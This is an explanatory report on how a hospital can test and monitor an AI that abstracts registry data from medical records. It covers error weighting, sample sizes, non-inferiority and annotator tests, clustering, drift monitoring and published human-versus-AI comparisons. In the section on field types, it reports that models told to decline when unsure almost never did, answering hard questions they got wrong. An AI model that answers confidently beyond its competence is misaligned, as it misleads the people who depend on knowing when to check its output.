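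How a study combines its graders' scores can also change how many errors it counts as severe. Wu and colleagues classed an error as severe only if all three raters did, and otherwise moved it down a class. Williams and colleagues averaged the two scores when both doctors had found the same error. If one doctor scored an error 5 and the other scored it 2, the average would be 3.5, below the threshold for permanent harm. Both rules reduce false alarms, but the severe count then omits some errors that one expert considered dangerous.

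Careless graders cause a bigger problem, even if they treat both sides alike. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid online workers to mark errors in AI-written descriptions of hotels. They then judged how 60 of the marked errors would affect the business. They found that 32 weren't errors, and only two were serious enough that a customer would probably want compensation or the company's reputation would suffer.

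Suppose the graders in the hospital's example wrongly call a small share of minor errors severe. Each mistake adds 24 points, and the abstractors' score rises more because they made 220 more minor errors than the AI. With correct grading, the AI's score is 280 points worse than the abstractors'. If the graders misjudge just over 5% of minor errors, that gap disappears, and at higher rates the AI scores better than the abstractors.

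Severe errors are also rare, which makes their rate hard to measure. In a test of 1,000 fields, the abstractors would make one severe error on average and the AI three. If the errors are independent, the AI would make no more severe errors than the abstractors in about 22% of such tests, even though its true rate is three times as high. The weighting magnifies the effect of chance, because one extra severe error in 1,000 fields raises the score by 250 points, almost as much as the difference between the AI's score and the abstractors'.

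An error's severity depends on what people later do with the data. A date of birth that is a year out hardly matters to someone calculating the average age of stroke patients. If a hospital uses the date to match test results to patients, the same mistake could put the results in the wrong person's record. A wrong telephone number matters little until a registry starts calling patients to ask about side effects.

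Severity can also depend on how many patients are affected. In Asgari and colleagues' guide to grading harm, one death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic", and a minor injury to several people ranks above the same injury to one. A grader who sees one record at a time can't apply such a scale to a mistake that the AI may have repeated in hundreds of other records.

The hospital should keep the error counts for each field and severity class, as well as the weighted score. A researcher who needs accurate birth dates can then apply different weights to the same counts. With only the scores of 740 and 1,020, that researcher would have to regrade the errors.

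## Testing the AI's work against the threshold

Suppose the hospital will accept an error rate of up to 5%. It checks 200 of the AI's fields and finds eight errors, or 4%. That isn't enough to show that the AI meets the limit, because an AI with a true error rate of exactly 5% would make eight errors or fewer in about a third of such samples.

### How many fields to check

The calculation is simplest when the hospital finds no errors at all. If the AI's true error rate is $p$ and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ fields right with probability $(1-p)^n$. The hospital wants an AI at the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of doing that, so it sets $(1-p)^n=0.05$ and solves for $n$:

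$$n=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Limit | Where the limit comes from | Fields to check, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6.57% | Pooled rate for human abstraction | 45 |
| 3% | CIBMTR's limit for critical fields | 99 |
| 0.5% | Popular overall level in clinical trials | 598 |
| 0.1% | Top of the popular range for critical fields | 2,995 |

When the limit $p$ is small, the number of fields needed is close to $3/p$. If the hospital wanted only a 1% chance of passing an AI whose error rate is at the limit, it would replace 0.05 with 0.01 and check 919 fields instead of 598.

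A test that allows no errors rejects a lot of good work. An AI with a true error rate of 3%, less than half the average in the abstraction literature, would still make at least one error in about 75% of samples of 45 fields. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe the two risks for language models in general: certifying an unreliable model and rejecting a reliable one. Their procedure fixes the chance of the first mistake in advance, then tries to make the second as unlikely as possible.

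The hospital can do this by checking more fields and allowing a few errors. In each row below, an AI with a true error rate of 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Fields checked | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 17% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 23% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | 37% |
| 311 | 9 | 90% | 54% |

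The closer the AI's true error rate is to the limit, the more fields the hospital needs to check. It should choose a row before the test starts. If it checks 59 fields, finds an error, and continues to 93 in the hope of passing, it gives an AI whose error rate is over the limit two chances to pass.

Testing several products also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If five AIs all had true rates exactly at the limit, there would be a 23% chance that at least one passed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this across every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

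*Measuring Data Quality* calls for a statistically appropriate sample, but it also reports two common rules that ignore the limit. The first sets the sample at one more than the square root of the number of patients, and the second sets it at 10% of them. These rules give 11 and 10 records for a study of 100 patients, and 101 and 1,000 records for a study of 10,000. The sample size a hospital needs depends mostly on its limit, and the number of patients hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of the total.

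A sample can also be large enough for one purpose and too small for another. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, used language models to turn about 300,000 hospital discharge summaries into tables. They wanted to know the accuracy for each section of the summary to within six percentage points, and assumed it would be about 80%. The usual formula gave 171 cases per section:

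$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.8\times0.2}{0.06^2}\approx171$$

Three doctors then checked the extracted items against the text. Accuracy ranged from 92.2% for test results to 99.8% for allergies. The error rate for test results was 7.8%, give or take 3.8 points, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11.6%. That precision is adequate for describing a research dataset, but a hospital with a 6.57% limit couldn't decide whether to accept the work. For the patient's condition at discharge, the error rate was 2.6%, give or take 3.15 points. The lower end of that range is below zero because the formula for the margin works poorly when there are few errors.

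### Allowing for uncertainty in the human rate

If a hospital uses its abstractors' error rate as the threshold, both that rate and the AI's are uncertain. Abstractors who get 6% of 500 sampled fields wrong could easily have a true rate of 4% or 8%. Treating the 6% as exact would make the hospital overconfident about the comparison.

A non-inferiority test allows for both uncertainties. It starts by assuming that the AI is worse than the abstractors by at least the margin $\delta$, and the AI passes only if the results make that assumption implausible. Writing $\hat e$ and $\hat h$ for the measured error rates of the AI and the abstractors, the AI passes if

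$$\hat e-\hat h+1.645\times SE<\delta$$

$SE$ is the standard error, or how much the difference would typically vary from sample to sample. The 1.645 gives an AI that is worse than the abstractors by exactly $\delta$ about a 5% chance of passing. With no margin, an AI exactly as accurate as the abstractors would also pass only 5% of the time, so a hospital that requires statistical proof of parity is in effect requiring an AI that makes fewer errors than people.

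Scoring both on the same records makes the test much more sensitive. Some fields are hard for everyone, and if the abstractors happen to get an unusually difficult sample, the AI gets it too. What matters is the fields that only one of them got wrong. If the AI alone was wrong on $b$ of $n$ fields and the abstractors alone were wrong on $c$, then

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the abstractors and the AI each make 120 errors on the same 2,000 fields, and both get 80 of those fields wrong. Each then makes 40 errors that the other doesn't, and the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference in error rates is 0.74 percentage points. The AI passes if the allowed margin is one point. If the same error rates had come from two separate samples of 2,000 fields, the upper end would have been 1.24 points and the AI would have failed.

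The hospital would need about 2,500 fields to give an equally accurate AI an 80% chance of passing if it scored the AI and the humans on the same fields. With separate samples, it would need about 7,000 for each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using the same questions to compare two language models and describes the extra precision as "free". It isn't quite free for a hospital that already has a human rate from old records, because the hospital has to run the AI on those records, but that takes less work than building a second reference standard.

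### The Alternative Annotator Test

Researchers who label text or images often have no reference standard, only several people's answers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a test of whether a language model may replace these people, who are known as annotators. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. It works as follows:

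1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, see whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model does at least as well as the annotator, allowing for a margin $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat for every annotator and correct for having run several tests.
5. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

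The margin accounts for a model costing less than a person. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 when the annotators were online workers, 0.15 when they were trained, and 0.2 when they were experts. They tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

The results could differ within a single dataset. For instance, when the models rated images of skin lesions, they passed the test for colour features but struggled with shape. A hospital using this test should therefore run it separately for each kind of field.

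The recommended margins are far too generous for registry work. With a margin of 0.2, the AI can pass even if the annotator beats it on up to 20 more items per 100 than it beats the annotator. If three abstractors each get 6% of yes-or-no fields wrong and an AI gets 15% wrong, all independently, an abstractor would on average beat the AI on only about eight more fields per 100 than the AI beats the abstractor. The AI would usually pass a test of 100 fields, despite making two and a half times as many errors as each abstractor.

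The test also measures agreement rather than accuracy. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories like these, the ideal model always gives the majority's answer, even where the majority is wrong. They also warn that someone could deliberately choose weak annotators to make a model look good, and ask researchers to report how well their annotators agree.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the test for data in which different people labelled different items, as happens when a registry divides records among its abstractors. Each item still needs at least three human answers. The adapted test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three answers to each, then swaps one answer for the model's. The model passes if the swap doesn't increase disagreement by more than about 10%. Under the default prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of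 model and dataset. With the best prompting method for each, they passed in 95.

One of their datasets, of small photographs, had known correct answers, so they could check the test itself. People were correct about 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset of everyday objects. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when people barely agreed with one another, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is clearly above chance.

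A hospital with a reference standard should use it to compare error rates directly. These tests are more useful for fields where experts can't settle the right answer.

### Clustered errors and the design effect

The sample sizes so far assume that errors are independent, but errors in the same medical record often aren't. If the AI confuses a patient's two hospital stays, it may get the admission date, the discharge date and the length of stay all wrong. The hospital therefore learns less from checking a 50th field in the same record than from checking a field in a new record.

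The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly errors in the same record go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if a record's fields are always all right or all wrong. If a single field has variance $v$, the number of errors in a record of $m$ fields has the variance

$$mv+m(m-1)\rho v=mv\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

Independent errors would give only $mv$. The part in square brackets is the design effect, by which the hospital has to multiply its sample size. With 50 fields per record and $\rho$ of 0.05, it is

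$$1+(50-1)\times0.05=3.45$$

The 598 fields for a 0.5% limit then become about 2,060, which is 42 records. Without clustering, 12 records would have been enough.

| $\rho$ | Design effect | Fields needed | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 598 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 891 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 2,063 | 42 |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 6,458 | 130 |
| 1 | 50 | 29,900 | 598 |

The hospital can check fewer fields in total by sampling fewer from each record and using more records. With ten random fields per record, the design effect falls to 1.45, and the hospital needs about 870 fields from 87 records. Whether this saves time depends on how long it takes to open a record and find the right pages.

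A hospital won't know $\rho$ until it runs a pilot, and 0.05 may be too low. Miller measured the effect of clustering on three standard language-model tests whose questions come in related groups. The last column shows the design effect, which is the square of the ratio of the standard errors.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Standard error with clustering, divided by the one without | Design effect |
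|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 |

MGSM contains the same maths problems in ten languages, and its design effect implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28. Registry fields from one record probably have less in common than translations of one question, but that is a guess.

An AI's errors can also cluster across records. An abstractor who misunderstands a form affects only the records they handle, but a hospital may send every record to the same AI. If one clinic's template puts the date of referral where other clinics put the date of diagnosis, the AI could make the same mistake in every record from that clinic. Scanned pages could also cause repeated errors, as could tables that lose their columns when software converts them to text.

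A small sample can miss such a group. If 2% of records use a certain template, a random sample of 42 records has a 43% chance of including none of them. The hospital should therefore sample some records from every site and every common format, then weight the results by each one's share of all records. If errors tend to occur together within a template, the hospital should treat the template as the cluster when it calculates the design effect, because fifty records that share one template may provide little information about other templates.

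### Running the AI more than once

Language models can give different answers to the same question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated runs and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

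The questions were based on ones that at least one model had got wrong, so the scores aren't typical error rates. But they show that a model's answers can vary a lot between runs, which a single-run score doesn't show. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a reason to be careful with scanned records.

If a hospital measures a 3% error rate, the AI could be getting the same 3% of fields wrong on every run or a different 3% each time, and the remedy depends on which it is. If each run had an independent 3% chance of error on every yes-or-no field, taking the majority answer from three runs would reduce the error rate to about 0.3%. If the AI always made the same mistakes, the majority answer would be wrong on the same fields, and the hospital would triple its computing bill without reducing errors.

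The hospital can run the AI four times on its test records and count the fields where the answer changes. In routine use, it could then send such fields to an abstractor. Extra runs don't make the sample bigger, though. Running the AI five times on 598 fields gives 2,990 answers, but those answers still cover only 598 fields, and treating them as independent would make the result look more precise than it is.

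The AI should be tested with the settings it will have in routine use. Many models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their answers are. Miller advises against lowering it just to make test results steadier, because this can also change the model's average score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites experiments in which accuracy varied between runs even at a temperature of zero, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

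### Using another model to do the scoring

Checking 2,000 fields by hand takes a long time, so a hospital may want a second model to mark the AI's answers as right or wrong. That model will make mistakes too. If it flags a share $t$ of the real errors and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the correct fields, then an AI exactly at the limit $L$ will have this share of its fields flagged:

$$tL+f(1-L)$$

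Suppose the limit is 5%, and the second model flags 80% of errors and 2% of correct fields. An AI with errors in exactly 5% of its fields would have 5.9% of them flagged. A hospital that compared the flagged share with 5% could reject an AI that was within the limit.

The hospital can estimate $t$ and $f$ by checking some fields by hand, but these estimates are also uncertain, so Feng and colleagues lower the passing mark. Say the hospital checks 1,000 fields by hand, finds 40 errors, and has the second model score another 10,000. By their formula, the AI would pass only if its estimated error rate, after correcting for the second model's mistakes, was below about 3.8%. If the hospital used only the 1,000 hand-checked fields, the AI would pass below 3.9%, so the 10,000 extra scores would not have helped.

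With a better second model that flagged 95% of errors and only 0.5% of correct fields, the passing mark would rise to about 4.4%. That would make it easier for a good AI to pass, but not a bad one. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which a second model helps, and a hospital should work them out before paying for one.

The choice of scoring model matters too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that when scoring models disagree, collecting more items doesn't reduce the resulting error. In a safety test in which three models scored 141 responses, Messing found that differences between the models accounted for about 44% of the variance in the average score. Using three models and three wordings of the instructions, instead of one of each, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A far larger design, at 120 times the cost, reduced it by only another 5%.

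### Monitoring the AI after acceptance

A passing result applies only to the records and software that the hospital tested, and both will change. *Measuring Data Quality* recommends comparing data at the beginning, middle and end of a clinical trial, and watching for sites whose data differ from the rest. A hospital that uses an AI indefinitely needs to check the AI's work at regular intervals instead.

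A control chart is a simple way to do this. The hospital plots the AI's error rate each month and investigates when it goes above an upper control limit. This is usually three standard errors above the accepted rate $\bar p$. With $n$ fields a month and a design effect $D$, it is

$$\bar p+3\sqrt{\frac{D\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the AI had a 4% error rate when the hospital accepted it. Each month someone checks 20 fields from each of 25 random records, for a total of 500 fields. With $\rho$ at 0.05, the design effect is 1.95 and the upper control limit is 7.7%. If the hospital ignored clustering, it would set the limit at 6.6%.

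| Month | Errors in 500 fields | Error rate | Above 6.6% | Above 7.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 18 | 3.6% | No | No |
| February | 24 | 4.8% | No | No |
| March | 21 | 4.2% | No | No |
| April | 27 | 5.4% | No | No |
| May | 35 | 7.0% | Yes | No |
| June | 41 | 8.2% | Yes | Yes |

The hospital should investigate in June. May's result could be chance, because a few bad records can produce that many errors. The hospital should first check where the errors occurred. If most of June's 41 errors come from one clinic, a new template is a likely cause.

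A chart like this detects large changes but often misses small ones. If the true error rate doubled to 8%, the hospital would have a better than even chance of noticing each month. If it rose from 4% to 6%, the monthly chance would be only about one in eight, and noticing would take eight months on average. The hospital can catch smaller changes by also plotting the combined rate for the past six months. Combining 3,000 fields lowers the upper control limit to about 5.5%, and a true rate of 6% would exceed that limit about 80% of the time.

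The hospital should retest the AI, without waiting for the chart, before using a new model or new instructions and whenever it knows the records have changed, for example after it buys new record software. A vendor may update its model without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice.

Retesting a new version can take fairly little expert time. The hospital runs the old and new versions on the same records, and experts check only the fields where the answers differ. Where the answers match, both versions are right or both are wrong, so those fields don't affect the difference between their error rates. Suppose the versions differ on 150 of 5,000 fields, and the experts find that only the new version is wrong on 80 of these, only the old one is wrong on 50, and both are wrong on 20. The new version makes 30 more errors, so its error rate is 0.6 percentage points higher. The hospital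 adds this to the old version's measured rate and compares the total with its original threshold.

Some of those 150 differences may have nothing to do with the update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests for changes in how models behave, and also compares two samples of answers from the same model. A hospital can do the same by running the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 100 fields, most of the 150 differences are probably ordinary variation. The paper's method also sets in advance how large a change would matter.

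The stored test records will gradually become less useful. Staff or the vendor may adjust the AI's instructions until it does well on those records, and the records won't include new treatments or new diseases, such as COVID-19 in 2020. Each retest should therefore include some recent records.

The human rate also goes out of date. Abstractors may get better software, or lose practice once the AI does most of the work. If the hospital sends them only the records that are difficult for the AI, their error rate will rise even if they are as careful as before. To keep the comparison fair, the hospital can have abstractors complete a small random sample of ordinary records from scratch, and score their answers alongside the AI's.

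Fifty records a year, with 50 fields each, would be enough to measure a human error rate of 6% to within about 1.7 percentage points, assuming the same $\rho$ of 0.05. One year's results would be too imprecise to detect a small change, but the hospital can combine several years' results. The hospital would also still have some people who know how to do the work if the AI fails a retest.

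## What direct comparisons of AI and people have found

A hospital that can't yet run its own test may look for someone else's. Several research teams have scored AI and people on the same documents, but they disagree about which makes fewer errors.

### Registry questions and ultrasound reports

The cardiac registry study of August 2026 comes closest to a hospital's real task. In its main part, Matheson and colleagues had two models answer 232 questions from the records of 25 patients, for a total of 4,214 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions, and Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model, answered the simpler ones. The models read unedited notes, but for most questions they saw only the kinds of document that abstractors had identified as relevant. They were right on 89.6% of the questions they answered, counting partial matches (2%) as correct.

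The two abstractors' 98% agreement implies an average accuracy of about 99% against the answers they later settled on, because one of them was right in most disagreements. The models differed from those answers on about 10% of questions. This comparison overstates the abstractors' accuracy, since any mistake they both made counts as correct, but the bias is probably too small to reverse the result. To be as accurate as the agreed answers, the models would have to have been right in half of the cases where they differed, which would mean that two certified abstractors had settled on a wrong answer to about 5% of all the questions.

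The team's ties to Carta Healthcare are a reason for some caution, because the company employs the abstractors and would benefit from a finding that hospitals still need them.

*Who Fails Where?*, from January 2026, also found that people did better. A clinical research assistant and three small models filled in a 185-field form for each of 49 reports on ultrasound scans for endometriosis. The research assistant got 98.4% of fields right and the best model, gpt-oss:20b, got 86.0%, which is about three wrong fields per report for the research assistant and 26 for the model. The other two models, llama3-8b and mistral-7b, scored 80.5% and 78.9%. Privacy requirements limited the team to models that could run on a personal computer with one graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

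The assistant and the model made different kinds of error. The assistant usually understood the report but broke the rules of the form, for example by reading a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not splitting them across three fields. The model had more trouble with negation and with matching a doctor's terms to the form's categories. The paper concludes that people and models have complementary strengths, but it gives no human accuracy for each type of field. The model's best result, 97.3% on dates, is below the assistant's overall score, so the assistant may have been more accurate on every type of field.

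### Data from research papers

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons, which was run within six systematic reviews. In one arm, a model extracted data from each research paper and a person checked its work, while in the other, people did everything. Judges who didn't know which arm an answer came from assessed 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

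| | AI, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted arm also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. These figures are useful to a hospital like Fairview, where an abstractor confirms or corrects each answer. They don't give an error rate for the AI alone, so a hospital can't use them to justify sending its answers straight to a registry.

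The two-point lead is also less certain than it looks. The confidence interval around each accuracy figure is about 0.6 points either way, which is what the formula for independent errors gives. But each study supplied about 148 items on average, and errors within a study may be correlated. If that correlation were 0.05, the design effect would be about 8.4, each margin would grow to 1.7 points, and the two intervals would overlap.

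*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a much bigger lead for AI. It compared otto-SR, an AI system, with graduate-level researchers at extracting 4,495 data points from 495 studies. Otto-SR got 93.1% right and the researchers got 79.7%. To build the reference standard, adjudicators reviewed the data from the original systematic reviews without knowing where each answer came from. According to UBC Wiki, otto-SR extracts data with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025.

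Christian Cao of the University of Toronto, who leads the project, described this as "superhuman performance" in a May 2026 conference abstract with the same title. But the researchers compared with otto-SR were right 79.7% of the time, more than nine points below the 89.0% that people working alone achieved in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues. Against that higher figure, otto-SR's lead would have been four points instead of 13. The two studies used different papers and asked for different data, so the task in the otto-SR study may have been harder.

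### How good the people were

People scored even lower in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), a study at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. Two residents, a fellow and a medical student filled in research fields from patients' records. Without the model's help, they were right 68% of the time. MedGemma 3, an open model from Google, scored 69.3% by itself, though on a slightly different set of fields. When the four corrected the model's output, their accuracy rose to 89%.

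The four spent a median of 9.4 minutes on each patient when working alone. The patients had a median of 279 notes, so they would have had about two seconds per note if they had opened them all. Some of the four's apparent errors may also be mistakes in the reference standard, which was created by one clinician.

| Study | People | People's accuracy | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheson and colleagues | Certified abstractors | About 99%, by their own standard | 89.6% |
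| *Who Fails Where?* | Research assistant | 98.4% | 86.0% |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | Systematic reviewers | 89.0% | 91.0%, after a human check |
| *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* | Graduate-level researchers | 79.7% | 93.1% |
| Neuse and colleagues | Residents, fellow and student | 68% | 69.3% |

In the first four studies, the AI's accuracy varied by about seven points and the people's by about 19. The AI was less accurate than the people in the studies where they were nearly perfect, and more accurate in the others. This doesn't prove that the choice of people decided the result, because a hard task lowers everybody's score.

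In a Stanford study, *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*, Dickerson, McClure and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on the records of 100 breast cancer patients. The median record was more than 3,100 pages long. One oncologist's answers served as the reference standard. For drug treatment, a second oncologist also abstracted the records, as research coordinators had done in 2022.

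The team measured how well two lists of treatments matched with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of entries on both lists divided by the number on either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two readers each list seven courses of treatment and six are the same, the similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. One wrong course therefore lowers the score by a quarter, even though it is only one of that reader's seven entries.

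| Compared with the first oncologist | Drugs prescribed | Exact courses of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Second oncologist | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Best two models | 0.91 and 0.90 | 0.77 and 0.73 |
| Research coordinators | 0.70 | 0.53 |

On courses of treatment, the same models fail a test of parity with an oncologist but easily pass one with the coordinators. The coordinators' score is a little unfair because part of their shortfall was in fine detail. When the team stopped distinguishing between drugs within two common classes, the coordinators' score rose to 0.65, while the weakest model scored 0.71.

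Dickerson and colleagues also checked whether the errors would change a study's conclusions. Median survival was 78.2 months with the oncologist's data and with data from either of the two best models. But in the oncologist's data, the death rate was 1.86 times as high in patients whose tumours lacked hormone receptors, with a confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.93. The models' data gave ratios of 1.66 and 1.60, and both intervals included 1, meaning no difference. The estimates didn't differ significantly from one another. Even so, a researcher using the usual 5% significance threshold would have reported a link from the oncologist's data but no clear link from the models'.

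### Agreement with human raters

Some teams check whether a model agrees with a person as often as two people agree with each other, without judging who is right. *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature*, an August 2026 study of 199 research abstracts, found that an August 2024 version of GPT-4o agreed with one of two human raters more than the raters agreed with each other.

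| Pair | F1 score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model and rater 1 | 0.821 | 0.874 |
| Model and rater 2 | 0.648 | 0.746 |
| Rater 1 and rater 2 | 0.693 | 0.877 |

The counts behind the scores explain most of this. The model found a relevant name in 26 abstracts, rater 1 in 30 and rater 2 in 45. The model and rater 1 agreed well largely because both found names in few abstracts. If rater 2's broader reading was right, the model missed about half of the abstracts with a relevant name. The model's advantage also disappears under balanced accuracy, which averages the agreement rate on abstracts with a name and the rate on abstracts without one.

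Newer models have produced similar results. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), people and GPT-5.6 labelled the mistakes in 60 logs of AI agents. The model agreed with the people on 88.0% of labels, and the people agreed with each other on 86.8%. This difference is well within the margin of error.

*Auto-Features* (2026) found a larger gap in a task about identifying car features, where an annotator could accept several links or none. The model's answer exactly matched a person's 67.2% of the time, and two people's answers matched 52.5% of the time. But the model worked on 1,301 tasks, and two people had both done only 108 of them. The gap could partly reflect how hard those 108 tasks were, since the model matched people on about 74% to 82% of tasks with at most one accepted link but on only 14% of those with four or more.

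Models don't always do better than people in such comparisons. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) asked people and four models to mark errors in translations. On most measures, people agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them, although agreement was never very high. The overlap between marked passages was 0.36 for two people and 0.33 for a person and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

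*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) calls GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano "indistinguishable" from experts. Three experts answered questions about each of 24 research papers, and the team checked whether adding a model to the group lowered the group's agreement. Four raters make six pairs, only three of which include the model. If the model agreed with each expert 10 points less than the experts agreed with one another, the group's average would fall by just five points. With so few papers, the test could easily miss a drop that small, and finding no significant difference doesn't show that the model is within a set margin of the experts. The test did detect lower agreement with the two Gemini 2.5 models, which too often said that a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer.

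### Raw records and clean documents

How hard a field is depends on where the answer has to come from. Dates show this well.

| What the model read | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One ultrasound report | Any date field | 97.3% |
| A cancer patient's reports, median 39 | Diagnosis or first treatment | About 55% exact, 85% within 30 days |
| A cardiac patient's whole record | Arrival at hospital | 20% |

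The cancer figures come from *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026), which had five models fill in eight fields for 5,939 patients in North Carolina. The table gives figures for the best models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5. With an ultrasound report, the model mostly has to copy a date into the right format. With a full record, it may find different arrival times in the ambulance, triage and nurse's notes, and has to choose the one the registry requires.

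Fuchs and colleagues took the registry's existing entries as correct, so their study gives no human error rate, and some of the models' apparent errors could be errors in the registry. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* describes a review of routine data from a radiation oncology department, in which about 7.5% of the data didn't match what the reviewers found.

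Models do much better on documents that gather the answers in one place. *General-purpose large language models can achieve physician-level accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 99.24% of 2,250 data points right on 50 simulated discharge summaries. On real summaries, Schwethelm and colleagues got their accuracies of 92% or more with two of Google's cheaper models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The doctor who wrote the discharge summary has already gone through the patient's stay and decided what mattered, so the model skips much of the work that leads human abstractors to make mistakes.

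Neither study scored people separately. In the title of the Gemini 3 Pro study, "physician-level" means that the model matched the answers people had agreed on, not that it matched a measured human accuracy.

Strict marking can lower scores even when the documents are clean. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro eight published papers on knee surgery and asked for 48 fields from each paper. An answer counted as fully correct only if it included every average, range and percentage that the paper reported. By the counts in their results, each model was fully correct on about 85% of fields. Counting partly correct answers as well, as the cardiac study did, would raise the figures to 93% for GPT-5.2 and 95% for Gemini 3 Pro.

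### The age of the models

The age of the models doesn't explain the conflicting results very well. Otto-SR, which used a model from early 2025, outperformed people, while a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did much worse than the human abstractors in the cardiac study. Within a single study, the choice of model usually mattered less than the type of question. The best and worst models for the ultrasound reports were seven points apart, and the two that Neuse and colleagues tested were 10 points apart, but the cardiac study's easiest and hardest types of question were 34 points apart. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a review of AI in health economics, describes a similar pattern in choosing papers for systematic reviews, where results varied more between reviews than between models.

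The published AI error rates are probably higher than those of current models. Gartlehner and colleagues used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much more capable models. Nobody can tell from the old results how many of the errors a new model would avoid, so a hospital should use a published comparison as a guide to which fields need the most testing.

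### Variation by field type

The cardiac study gives the most detailed breakdown. Before the test, the abstractors sorted the questions by how much clinical reasoning each needed. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers.

| Type of question | Questions | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | 62 | 96.1% | 78% to 100% |
| Whether a condition is present | 41 | 94.9% | 68% to 100% |
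| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% | 48% to 100% |
| Laboratory values and measurements | 10 | 90.1% | 72% to 100% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% | 12% to 100% |
| Event timing | 4 | 62.0% | 20% to 88% |

The models got every date of birth right, but they gave the correct reason for a visit to the catheterisation laboratory for only three of the 25 patients. Although told to decline when they weren't confident, they answered that question every time. Even on event timing, they declined less than 5% of the time. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on these models to hand the difficult questions to a person.

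The 62% for event timing is a rough figure because it averages only four questions, with accuracies of 20%, 60%, 80% and 88%. For three of the four, the models had to search the patient's entire record, whereas for other questions they saw a narrower set of documents, so some of the drop may come from the amount of text rather than the reasoning involved.

There are no separate human figures for each question type, but the abstractors' overall agreement puts a rough limit on how often they disagreed on any one type. Clinical interpretation and event timing made up about 17% of the questions in the table. If all of the abstractors' disagreements had been on those questions, they would have disagreed on about 12% of them. Their average accuracy there would still have been about 94% by their own standard, compared with 74% for the models.

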